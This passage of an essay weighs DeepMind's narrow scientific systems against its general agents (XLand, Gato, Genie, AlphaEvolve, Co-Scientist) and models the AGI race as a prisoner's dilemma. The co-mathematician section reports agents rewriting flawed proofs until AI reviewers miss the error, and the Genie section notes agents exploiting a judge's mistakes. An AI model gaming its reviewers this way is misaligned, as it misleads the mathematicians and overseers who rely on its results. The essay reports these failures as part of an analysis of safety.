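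The reply is strongest for work done on a computer, since an agent that can write code should be able to run a protein-design program. The separation holds up better in the laboratory, where over 90% of Hong's participants failed to complete the core tasks and where Ikonomova and colleagues found that testing designs took considerable skill. Laboratory robots that take instructions from a language model could eventually remove part of this barrier. Sandbrink adds that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, and that AI agents could let a small group do the work of a large one. We can't tell from Hong's trial how close this is, because its participants asked chatbots for advice and did the work by hand.

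### What "safer" can mean

Anyone who calls narrow scientific AI safer needs to say which risk is lower, and compared with what. The entries below are rough judgements based on the evidence so far, and those in the last column are the most uncertain.

| Risk | Structure predictor | Design tool | Chatbot | General agent with design tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Negligible | Negligible | Limited while people must act | Highest of the four |
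| Misuse by experts | Probably small | Could make the worst attacks worse | Could save time and fill gaps | Could do both |
| Misuse by novices | Small without training | Small without training | Modest help in the mid-2025 trial | Potentially much greater |

Narrow systems have a clear advantage in the first row. In the second row, a narrow design tool may be more dangerous than a chatbot, so a laboratory that gave up general models to build better design tools could reduce one risk while increasing another.

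The table also leaves out the harm these systems prevent. Griffin and colleagues count natural outbreaks as a biosecurity risk, and cite an estimate of 27 million excess deaths from COVID-19. They describe how Oxford researchers used AlphaFold to help determine the structure of a malaria protein that a vaccine could target. Malaria kills about 610,000 people a year, so a tool that slightly increased the risk of a deliberate attack could still save lives overall if it sped up a good vaccine. That argument is much harder to make for a tool that could help someone start a pandemic, because a single successful attack could outweigh decades of benefits.

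The risk from a narrow tool also depends on which other systems exist. In the history Hassabis says he would have preferred, specialists would have had many tools like AlphaFold for years before the public had a chatbot, let alone an agent that could run them. A developer who releases the same tools in 2026 releases them to people who already have general models, and has to assess the tools with those models in mind.

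## DeepMind's research on general agents

On 22 July 2021, DeepMind opened its public database of AlphaFold predictions. Five days later, it announced an agent that could play games it had not encountered in training, inside a simulated world called XLand. The laboratory has worked on both kinds of system ever since. It followed XLand with Gato in 2022, the Adaptive Agent in 2023, SIMA in 2024 and the Genie world models, the fourth of which appeared in October 2026.

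These projects use quite different methods, but they share the problem that people can't design training tasks by hand fast enough. While a language model can learn from the enormous amount of text people have already written, an agent learns from tasks, and reinforcement learning mostly makes it good at the ones it has practised. DeepMind had to train AlphaZero from scratch for each board game, for example. An agent that can cope with almost anything therefore needs a vast supply of different tasks. DeepMind's main answer has been to use software to generate the tasks and, later, the worlds in which they take place.

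### XLand's generated games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a combination of a world, a game and the other players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps that software assembles from standard pieces, with loose cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in it. The game gives each player a goal, which software builds from simple relations (being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it) and their opposites. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to keep an opponent in view.

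A game lasts two minutes, divided into 900 steps, and a player earns one point for every step at which its goal is satisfied. The simulator tracks the position of every object, so the score is exact. The agent receives only a first-person view and its own goal, not its score, so it has to judge from the view whether it has succeeded.

Most randomly generated tasks would teach an agent very little, because they are too easy or far too hard. The training software therefore has both the agent and a player that moves at random play each candidate task ten times. It keeps the task if the agent reliably beats the random player, the random player does badly, and the agent seldom gets a high score. As the agent improves, harder tasks pass this filter. When the researchers removed only this filter, a measure of the agent's performance on its weaker tasks fell by about 65%.

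DeepMind trained several agents at a time over five generations, with each generation starting by imitating the best agent of the last. According to its paper *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation went through 3.4 million different tasks and 200 billion steps, which is more than 800 years of play at the simulator's normal speed.

The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of the tasks the researchers had held back from training. The rest turned out to be impossible even for a person, for example because the agent had to make an unwilling opponent hold something. Its median score was 112%, where 100% is roughly what the best mix of DeepMind's own trained players would get. The agent was therefore better than its predecessors, but this score doesn't show how it compares with people.

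The agent also did well at test games designed by people, such as hide and seek and capture the flag. In one test it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that no ramp led to, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it.

The agents did generalise, but within limits. Every XLand world has the same physics, the same controls, three colours of object and four shapes. Hide and seek was new to the agents, but they had often trained on games in which their goal was to see the other player. In its announcement, DeepMind concedes that the clever behaviours "often appear to be accidental", though they occur consistently, and describes the agents as starting to be generally capable "within this task space". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Generally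 capable agents emerge from open-ended play* was more impressed, calling the work "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI", after the first of OpenAI's GPT language models. The commenter expected an equivalent of GPT-3, a far more capable successor, within two more papers.

### Gato and learning by imitation

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) took a different approach to generality with Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent*. They converted text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into sequences of numbers, and trained a single network of 1.2 billion parameters to predict the next piece of text or the next action. Gato is essentially a language model whose training data includes recorded actions. With the same weights, it can caption a photograph, play an Atari game or stack blocks with a robot arm, depending on the input that comes before.

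The recordings came mostly from previously trained specialist agents, each good at one task or a small group of tasks. The researchers generally kept only recordings in which the specialist scored at least 80% of its best sustained performance. Gato's breadth therefore depended on learning to copy many narrow systems.

Gato copied the specialist agents fairly well, scoring more than half as much as they did on over 450 of 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, but a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44. At this size, then, training on many kinds of tasks made Gato worse at Atari. As a chatbot, it often gave superficial or wrong replies.

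A general agent should also learn new tasks faster because of what it already knows. To test this, the researchers held four tasks out of training, then gave a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the other data helped with balancing a pole and with an assembly task. In a game of collecting apples, training only on similar games produced nearly the best possible performance. In Atari boxing, earlier training didn't help, and a network trained from scratch seemed to do better. The researchers suspected that the game looked too different from the rest of the data.

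Gato did better with the robot arm. Every recording of the arm in its training data showed a red block being placed on a blue one. After further training that included 500 demonstrations of placing blue on green, Gato succeeded at the new task in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on the new task's data.

*A Generalist Agent* thus shows transfer between some tasks and none between others, which falls short of general intelligence. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) likewise judged that Gato did "not fully benefit from a shared framework". Later work gives the idea of a generalist agent more support than Gato's results did. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) started from a language model that could already interpret images and trained it to act. The resulting agent performed nearly as well as specialist systems or better,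 which suggests that Gato's main weakness was its limited prior knowledge.

Reed and colleagues wrote that the tools for mitigating harms from generalist agents were "relatively underdeveloped" and needed more research before anyone deployed such agents. They worried that behaviour from one setting, such as fighting in an arcade game, might appear in another, and that control could become harder once one agent operated in many kinds of body. They had no plans to release Gato to users. But they expected Gato's performance to improve with size, and proposed to build a useful general-purpose agent by scaling up the same approach.

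### The Adaptive Agent

Gato needed extra training for each new task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by a DeepMind team, describes an agent that learns during the task. The team added rules to XLand for what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The software can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent must find them by experiment. The paper compares one such task to a toy version of experimental chemistry.

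The agent gets several attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory. Training rewards it across the whole series, which encourages it to use early attempts to learn how the world works and later ones to apply what it found. After training, the engineers freeze the network, so any further improvement comes from what the agent remembers. The agent did better with more attempts on over 80% of the test tasks.

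The team then compared the agent with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and on most tasks the agent improved at least as quickly as the people, especially over the first few attempts. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The agent failed a few tasks that people could do. One required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. People failed some other tasks, probably because those tasks required very fine control.

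"Human timescale" is thus a fair description of how fast the agent learned XLand's puzzles after 100 billion steps of practice on similar ones. That speed is weak evidence of how fast it would learn anything else. In the tool task, for example, people could draw on experience of tools from the rest of their lives, while the agent had only XLand.

The study's findings about the supply of training tasks have probably mattered more. When the team increased the pool of tasks from 200 million to 25 billion, scores on unseen tasks rose, and the larger of two networks improved more than the smaller. Bigger networks also benefited more from their size when the landscapes were more complex. If that continues to hold, a laboratory that wants more general agents should look for a source of richer training worlds than those built from coloured blocks.

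### Genie and SIMA

Genie was an attempt to build interactive worlds by learning from video. The first version, described in *Genie* (2024), was trained on video with no record of which buttons anyone had pressed, so the model had to infer a set of actions that explained how one frame led to the next. A user could then supply a picture and choose actions, and the model would generate the frames that followed. It could draw on only 16 frames at a time and produced about one frame a second.

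Researchers call such a system a world model because it predicts how an environment will change and how actions affect it. Its early successors improved quickly. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) reports that Genie 2, from December 2024, built larger and roughly three-dimensional spaces from a single image. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reports that Genie 2 did not retain anything that had been out of view for more than about ten seconds, and was too slow to run in real time. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced worlds that users could create from a typed description and explore at 24 frames a second, and that would stay consistent for a few minutes.

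Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. It adds sound and lets users change the weather or introduce a character while a scene is running. Press reports say a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. This seems inconsistent with the few minutes DeepMind had claimed for Genie 3, unless the two figures measure different things.

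People can play with these worlds, but Google DeepMind also wants to train agents in them. When it introduced Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) said a shortage of rich and varied environments had held back more general agents, and that Genie could offer "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds".

Google DeepMind introduced SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in ordinary language, in March 2024. SIMA plays video games as a person would, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Its successor runs on Gemini, and Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) call it a "generalist embodied agent" in *SIMA 2*. An embodied agent acts through a body, which may be simulated. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* names SIMA as an agent that could learn new skills in generated worlds. It also describes an experiment in which a Gemini model wrote a step-by-step plan for a robot while Genie 4 rendered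 the result.

It is unclear how well this will work. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* points out that two minutes is short for a long training run. But an XLand game also lasted two minutes, and the Adaptive Agent's attempts were even shorter, so length may not be the main obstacle.

The computing power required is a bigger problem. XLand's simulator ran thousands of times faster than real time. It would take about ten thousand copies of a generated world, running in real time day and night for a month, to supply as much play as one XLand agent had. An agent built on Gemini might need much less practice because Gemini has already learned a great deal, but it would still need some.

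Scoring an agent is also harder in Genie than in XLand. XLand's software could look up whether the sphere was near the pyramid. Genie produces pictures, so another system has to judge from them whether the agent succeeded, and an agent in training will tend to find that system's mistakes. The agent may also learn from the world model's mistakes. Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects can drift or change as a simulation runs. One of its examples for Genie 4 shows a robot arm dispensing liquid into a laboratory plate and setting off tiny electric sparks, because the prompt asked for them. A simulation that follows its prompt in this way is useful for practising movements but not for checking chemistry.

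Hassabis is cautious about how far game-playing methods will apply beyond games. He told Kantrowitz that systems like AlphaZero had learned from scratch only in "much narrower domains", that games are much easier than "the messy real world", and that the question now is whether to combine such learning with large foundation models. SIMA 2 combines them in roughly this way. The commenter who expected XLand's successors to reach GPT-3's level within two papers was right that general agents were coming, but those in wide use in 2026 developed mainly from language models.

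### Agents and science on the same calendar

The table sets the agent projects beside some of the scientific ones.

| Year | Agents and generated worlds | Scientific systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | XLand (July) | AlphaFold database (July) |
| 2022 | Gato (May) | Database grows to over 200 million proteins (July) |
| 2023 | Adaptive Agent (January) | FunSearch (December) |
| 2024 | Genie (February), SIMA (March), Genie 2 (December) | AlphaFold 3 (May), AlphaProof's Olympiad result (July) |
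| 2025 | Genie 3 (August), SIMA 2 report (December) | Full account of AlphaProof (November) |
| 2026 | Genie 4 (October) | Break-up of the AlphaFold team reported (July) |

DeepMind's public statements about its agents are evidence against the claim that it hid its pursuit of general capabilities behind its science. When it announced XLand, the company said that its mission of "solving intelligence to advance science and humanity" had led it to look for more general agents. *A Generalist Agent*, the Gato paper, gave the network's size, its training time and the share of each dataset. In Google's *Project Genie*, which offered Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States, the company contrasts its older agents for chess and Go with what AGI requires, and says it developed Genie 3 to support its "AGI mission".

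DeepMind has become less open about its methods than about its aims. In *Genie 2*, Willison (2024) described the model as new research, "so nothing we can play with", and the public page for Genie 4 gives neither the model's size nor its training data. This is ordinary commercial secrecy, and DeepMind clearly stated the systems' purpose on its own website.

DeepMind presented XLand 16 months before ChatGPT's release and Gato six months before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was on the path of AlphaFold until ChatGPT diverted it. "A Generalist Agent", the Gato paper by Reed and colleagues, also gave a reason for preferring general systems that had nothing to do with any rival's product. It said that generic models that make better use of computing power have historically tended to overtake specialised ones "eventually". A laboratory that believed this would see a narrow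 system as a good way to solve a current problem, but would expect general systems to work better in the long run.

Hassabis took part in this research himself. *SIMA 2* lists him and Shane Legg among its authors, and the reference list of *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026), a paper on another world model, names him as an author of Genie 2.

This record is consistent with the history Hassabis says he would have preferred, in which AGI research continued alongside more projects like AlphaFold. XLand, Gato and the Adaptive Agent were AGI research that DeepMind didn't offer to the public. Critics of the AGI race who point to AlphaFold often have a stricter policy in mind, under which a developer would hold off building general agents until narrow systems had delivered most of what they could. These publications show no sign that DeepMind ever adopted that policy, and the work they describe is evidence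 that it didn't.

The argument that a careful laboratory should study agents in simulated worlds is good for DeepMind's early systems but weaker for its later ones. Google DeepMind calls games ideal for testing AI safely, and an XLand agent could do nothing outside XLand. But *Genie 4* says that training agents in more realistic worlds "brings us closer to their successful deployment in the physical world", and a simulation protects people only as long as the developer intends to keep the agent inside it.

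Publication dates don't show how DeepMind divided its staff and computers between science and general agents, so they can't establish which mattered more to the company. The XLand paper names 17 people and *SIMA 2* names 65, which suggests that the agent work grew, but author lists are a crude measure. Determining which had priority in practice would require budgets and staffing records, which DeepMind has not published.

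## Scientific systems built on Gemini

Since 2025, Google DeepMind has used Gemini for much of its scientific work. AlphaFold and most of the laboratory's other early scientific systems each used a neural network designed and trained for one problem. The newer systems use a general language model, with software around it that supplies tasks, tools and criticism.

Matrix multiplication shows the change. Matrices are grids of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly when they train or run a neural network. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, searched for ways to do this in fewer steps. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts it with AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that works on the same problem among many others. AlphaTensor was a specialised network that learned by reinforcement learning, whereas AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini's existing training and can be given a new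 problem without training a new network.

AlphaEvolve also did better than AlphaTensor at matrix multiplication, AlphaTensor's speciality. The school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. For matrices of this size, AlphaTensor had found improvements only in binary arithmetic. This is a single problem, but it shows that a more general system can outperform a specialised one within its speciality.

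### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve extends FunSearch from single functions to whole programs. Both systems repeatedly propose code, score it automatically and select from the results. AlphaEvolve's user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly and, typically, the scoring program, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator. Two Gemini models then suggest changes to the better programs so far. The faster model offers a wide range of ideas, while the more powerful one makes fewer but deeper suggestions. The evaluator scores each new program, and AlphaEvolve uses the scores to help choose which programs to include in later prompts.

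Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases, beat it in 20%, and did worse in the remaining 5% or so. One improvement was to the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, which anyone with the coordinates can check by calculating distances.

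According to Google DeepMind, most of these experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding constraints they hadn't thought to state and working out what to reward so that the system would produce valid solutions. The two accounts are probably compatible, since famous open problems, unlike most research questions, already have exact statements.

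Mario Krenn, who leads the Artificial Scientist Lab, called the original paper "quite spectacular" in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. At the time, researchers outside Google could not use the system. Google made it generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a Google product manager.

### The effect on Gemini's own development

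Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. One of the resulting programs helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025, the program had been running for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. That gain is spread across all of Google's services, and only part of it goes to AI research.

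AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made one heavily used routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This result was separate from the 48-step method for 4 × 4 matrices. The system also proposed a simpler arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips.

A 1% saving would end a 100-day training run only one day early. Judging by the two percentages, the routine had taken up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup to it could have saved more than that. Google would need about 69 savings of 1% to halve the training time. Saving engineers' time may matter more, because work on such routines fell from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

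A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips, called TPUs. In two days, the system had found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of data), a job that had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's other chief scientist, wrote of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

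This creates a feedback loop in which a better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better at programming, and AlphaEvolve then makes Gemini cheaper to train. The Decoder reports that the company could also train its language models on what AlphaEvolve has found. The published gains do not suggest a runaway process. Engineers still decide what to optimise and what to install, and a new chip takes years to design and manufacture.

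Even so, the loop is a problem for the idea that a laboratory can deliver scientific benefits while taking its time over AGI. AlphaFold's protein structures did not speed up the training of language models. AlphaEvolve, however, searches both for arrangements of spheres and for ways to train Gemini faster, and improving it at one task is likely to help with the other. A laboratory that expanded this kind of science would probably reach more general systems sooner, even if its reasons were entirely sincere.

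### Co-Scientist and its laboratory tests

For most scientific questions, no program can score an answer in seconds. Co-Scientist, which Google introduced in February 2025 as the AI co-scientist, is an attempt to apply a similar cycle of proposal and selection to these questions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that all run on Gemini 2.0 but have different instructions.

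A scientist types in a research goal. The generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and the reflection agent criticises them as a peer reviewer would. The ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate, and picking a winner from each pair. The evolution agent rewrites and combines the leading hypotheses, while other agents group similar ideas and look for recurring faults. The cycle repeats, and at the end the scientist gets a ranked list of hypotheses with a research overview.

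The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Under the usual formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

so a lead of 200 points means winning about three comparisons in four. Over 203 research goals, ratings rose the longer Co-Scientist worked. But Gemini judges the contests, so a higher rating means that Gemini finds the hypothesis more convincing. Gottweis and colleagues say plainly that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

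They also asked human experts to rank the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 problems. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best. That is only slightly better than 2.5, the average each system would get if all four were equally good. The paper says larger studies are needed to draw reliable conclusions.

The laboratory tests are better evidence. In the first, the researchers asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 of the top suggestions and chose five, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. There was already evidence for some of these drugs. One, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment.

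The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked the top three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked in some cells. It halved growth at 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line and at 180 nanomolar in a line of non-leukaemic cells, so some dose might harm the cancer and spare other cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, more than the non-leukaemic cells did.

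Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Five had a clearly stronger joint effect than expected in one leukaemia cell line, and three did in another. These results show that the system can suggest ideas worth testing, but without a comparison group, they don't show how much it adds to what experts would have tried anyway. Oncologists who picked drugs without Co-Scientist might have had just as many successes, or far fewer.

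A third group of tests looked at liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of target for treatment, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already used to treat cancer.

In the best-known test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry antibiotic resistance, spread between different species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not published it, so the test was blind, like CASP's. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first, which was that the DNA uses the tails of various viruses that infect bacteria. However, the test had only one question, and the people who wrote it already knew the answer.

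### Mathematics without a proof checker

AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer could check, but it needed people to translate the problems into formal language and took days of computing. In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers, did better without computer-checkable proofs. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, Hassabis said that it worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour limit.

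Working in ordinary language removed the translation step and the risk of proving a mistranslated statement, but also the automatic guarantee that each proof was valid. Official Olympiad judges read the solutions instead, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. People can do this well for six problems with known solutions, but checking thousands of pages of new mathematics would be much harder.

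*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) applies Deep Think and other Gemini models to mathematical research. A mathematician first agrees on a question and goals with a coordinating agent. That agent assigns the goals to other agents, which search the literature, write and run code, and prompt Deep Think for proofs. All reviewer agents must approve a report before the system can mark it complete. The proofs are all informal, though the paper suggests that AlphaProof could be added later for results that existing formal libraries can express.

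The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system to settle a question in group theory from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open problems. One agent had written a proof, and a reviewer agent had found a gap in it. Lackenby read the rejected proof, found its strategy very clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap. He thought the system worked best for someone who already knew the area. Other early users found it less effective.

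The system also set a record on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI. It solved 23 of 48 (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly runs on. Epoch entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. But the system had up to 48 hours per problem and, unlike in Epoch's normal tests, no limit on how much text it could generate, so some of the improvement may come from extra computing rather than from the way the agents divide the work.

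According to the summary in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch then reviewed all four tiers of the test and found errors in 42% of the 350 problems. It revised 135 and removed 12. The 48% score may be too low, because a wrong answer key usually causes correct answers to be marked as mistakes. The comparison with the 19% score is less affected, because both scores come from the same uncorrected set.

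Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing can fail. Occasionally an agent that can't repair an argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the error. People can also find such arguments hard to untangle. In other cases the agents disagree endlessly and their reasoning gets worse with each round, which users call a "death spiral". The paper also warns that the system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to check it.

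These failures weaken the claim that scientific AI is safer because people can check its results. Unlike Lean, a language-model reviewer can end up accepting a flawed result after repeated attempts. It may well also miss the same errors as the agent it reviews, because the two run on similar models.

### Gemini for Science and the specialised models

In May 2026 Google collected several of these systems under the name Gemini for Science. One tool generates hypotheses with Co-Scientist, another uses AlphaEvolve and a related system to write and score thousands of variations of a scientific program, and a third searches the literature. In the announcement, *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias say the new era of discovery will come from "general agents", not "narrow, specialized models", though Kohli's programme had for nine years given each project one grand challenge.

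Google still builds specialised models. AlphaGenome, introduced in 2025, analyses up to a million letters of DNA at a time and predicts how changes to the sequence would affect gene activity. Google trained its weather models, such as GraphCast and GenCast, on about four decades of records. Their forecasts are among the easiest scientific predictions to check, because anyone can compare them with the actual weather within days.

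However, general systems now use some specialised models as tools. Gemini for Science includes a package called Science Skills, which lets an agent use more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database and AlphaGenome. AlphaFold is as narrow as before, but a general system now chooses when to consult it. Kohli and Matias say that Google's researchers used Science Skills to do an analysis in minutes that normally takes hours, and that this led to new ideas about a rare genetic disease.

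Automated laboratories would extend this from databases to physical experiments. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it planned to open one in Britain in 2026, where robots would make and test new materials, with Gemini built into the work. Gottweis and colleagues envision a similar future for Co-Scientist, which would propose hypotheses, have machines test them and learn from the results. In the experiments they report, people still chose what to test and oversaw the laboratory work.

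The table applies the three tests of the safer-path argument to each system.

| System | Is it narrow? | What checks the result? | Is it still a tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | Yes | Laboratory measurements | Yes |
| Weather models | Yes | The weather, within days | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | No, but it works on one scored problem at a time | The user's evaluator | Partly; it writes and tests code in a fixed loop |
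| Co-Scientist | No | Other Gemini agents, then experiments | Mostly; it searches and proposes, and people experiment |
| Deep Think at the Olympiad | No | Human judges | Yes; it only gave answers |
| AI co-mathematician | Only in its assignment | AI reviewers, then mathematicians | No; it plans and works alone for hours |
| Agent with Science Skills | No | Depends on the task | No; it chooses and operates other tools |

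### Whether a general model is the better instrument

Part of the case for general models is that they take less work to apply to new problems. AlphaFold took a specialist team several years, whereas a user can set up AlphaEvolve for a new problem in hours, or months if the goal is hard to specify. Co-Scientist needs only a description in plain English, and Gottweis and colleagues say its developers can replace its language model with a better one without retraining the system. Any improvement to Gemini could therefore help both leukaemia research and group theory.

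General models can also work where nobody has collected the data to train a specialised one. Engineers had no database of scored hypotheses about bacterial DNA to train on, for example. A model trained on text about both cancer and liver disease can also suggest a cancer drug as a treatment for liver disease.

But Science Skills also shows the limits of this case. An agent still needs AlphaFold's database because Gemini can't predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold does. For tasks with good data and a clear measure of success, the specialised model still does the hard part, and the agent makes the work faster and more convenient. In Google's own example, the agent saved some hours. That would hardly be noticeable in a ten-year drug programme, though it could add up across the thousands of analyses researchers run in that time.

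The evidence therefore supports using general models to generate questions, search and write programs, and specialised models to make many of the predictions. Human scientists could also do the general models' work, but more slowly. Whether the general agent is worth its risks depends largely on how much time it saves, and the published tests provide little evidence of this because they seldom compare scientists who have the agent with scientists who have only the specialised tools.

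### What happens to the safety argument

Gemini, unlike AlphaFold, has a great deal of information about people and off switches, and giving it a scientific task doesn't remove that information. Co-Scientist's default criteria include safety, and its designers intend it not to help with harmful research. An instruction like that may work well, but it can fail in ways that AlphaFold's lack of that information can't. The AI co-mathematician combines broad knowledge with autonomy. Zheng and colleagues write that current models are far worse than people at judging what to do when the system runs into unexpected difficulties.

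The co-mathematician's safety now depends on how Gemini behaves and on what its developers let it access. This doesn't mean it is likely to escape anyone's control. It works on mathematics for people who want proofs, and its worst reported behaviour is presenting a bad argument as a good one. But anyone who calls it safe has to make the same argument they would make for any other Gemini agent, and AlphaFold's record doesn't support that argument.

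The co-mathematician also reverses the sequence in Hassabis's preferred history, in which scientific systems come before general models. It uses standard commercial models with no special training, so Google had to build Gemini first. A developer who wants better systems of this kind therefore has a scientific reason to want a more capable general model.

Google could answer that Gemini exists anyway, and that using it for science adds little risk and a good deal of benefit. This is a reasonable defence of Co-Scientist in 2026, but it doesn't defend the earlier decision to build Gemini. It also becomes weaker each time scientific uses serve as a reason to build the next model.

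AlphaEvolve may offer a compromise, because it uses a general model to write narrow programs. Google has used it to improve DeepConsensus, a specialised model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and this cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also helped a specialised model for electricity grids find workable solutions to a planning problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. The program it wrote for Google's data centres is short and readable enough for engineers to inspect before installing it. A cautious laboratory could keep the general model in a restricted environment, have it write programs that a strong evaluator tests, and release only the programs.

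That would preserve much of what made AlphaFold reassuring to the people who use the results. But it would work only for problems whose solutions a computer can score, which excludes most of what Co-Scientist does. The laboratory would also still own a capable general model and a proven method for making its successor cheaper to train.

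## Whether a slower scientific path was available in a race

Hassabis wanted an extra decade or two for AGI, but he could have had it only if other developers had also been willing to wait. McDowell reports that at Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis said AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. If he is right, DeepMind could have sincerely preferred a slower path but been unable to take it.

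### What makes competition a race

An AGI race is competition in which each developer moves faster, or takes less care, because it expects others to. This tends to happen when finishing first is worth far more than finishing second and taking care slows development. Most competition isn't a race in this sense. Two carmakers can both make money, and one that skimps on brakes will probably lose customers and end up in court.

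One sign that a developer is racing is that it would slow down if it knew its rivals would too. If it would carry on at the same speed, because it wants the revenue or thinks patients can't wait for cures, an agreement with its rivals would not change much. Hassabis's comments on how he would have preferred AI to develop suggest that he would slow down, though nobody has been able to test this.

### A game with two laboratories

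Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to work carefully or rush. The numbers stand for everything a laboratory wants, including profit, influence and safety.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If laboratory B is careful, laboratory A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't solve it, because each laboratory still gains a point by breaking its promise.

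A binding agreement changes the payoffs. Suppose a regulator catches a racing laboratory with probability p and imposes a penalty of F points. The average penalty for racing is then p × F, and care is the better choice whenever this is more than 1. A penalty of 2 points works if the regulator catches more than half of offenders, and a penalty of 10 works if it catches more than a tenth. If nobody can verify what the laboratories are doing, p is zero and no penalty is large enough.

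Verification can also help without a regulator if the game has many rounds. Suppose there are ten, and each laboratory is careful until it sees the other race, then races in every later round. Two careful laboratories get 30 points each. A laboratory that races from the start gets only 4 + 9 × 2 = 22 if it is caught after one round, but 6 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 32 if nobody notices for six. Inspectors therefore have to detect racing quickly. They are least useful near the end, when rivals have no time to respond, which matters because Hassabis thinks AGI is only a few years away.

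This argument depends on the lone racer getting 4. A developer who thought that haste would probably be a disaster for the winner too might put that number at 2.5. Each developer would then do best by matching the other's choice. Two such developers would be careful if they had good evidence that the other was too, even without a penalty for haste. The heads of AI laboratories often say they fear a catastrophe that would not spare them. If they mean it, verification might achieve a good deal by itself.

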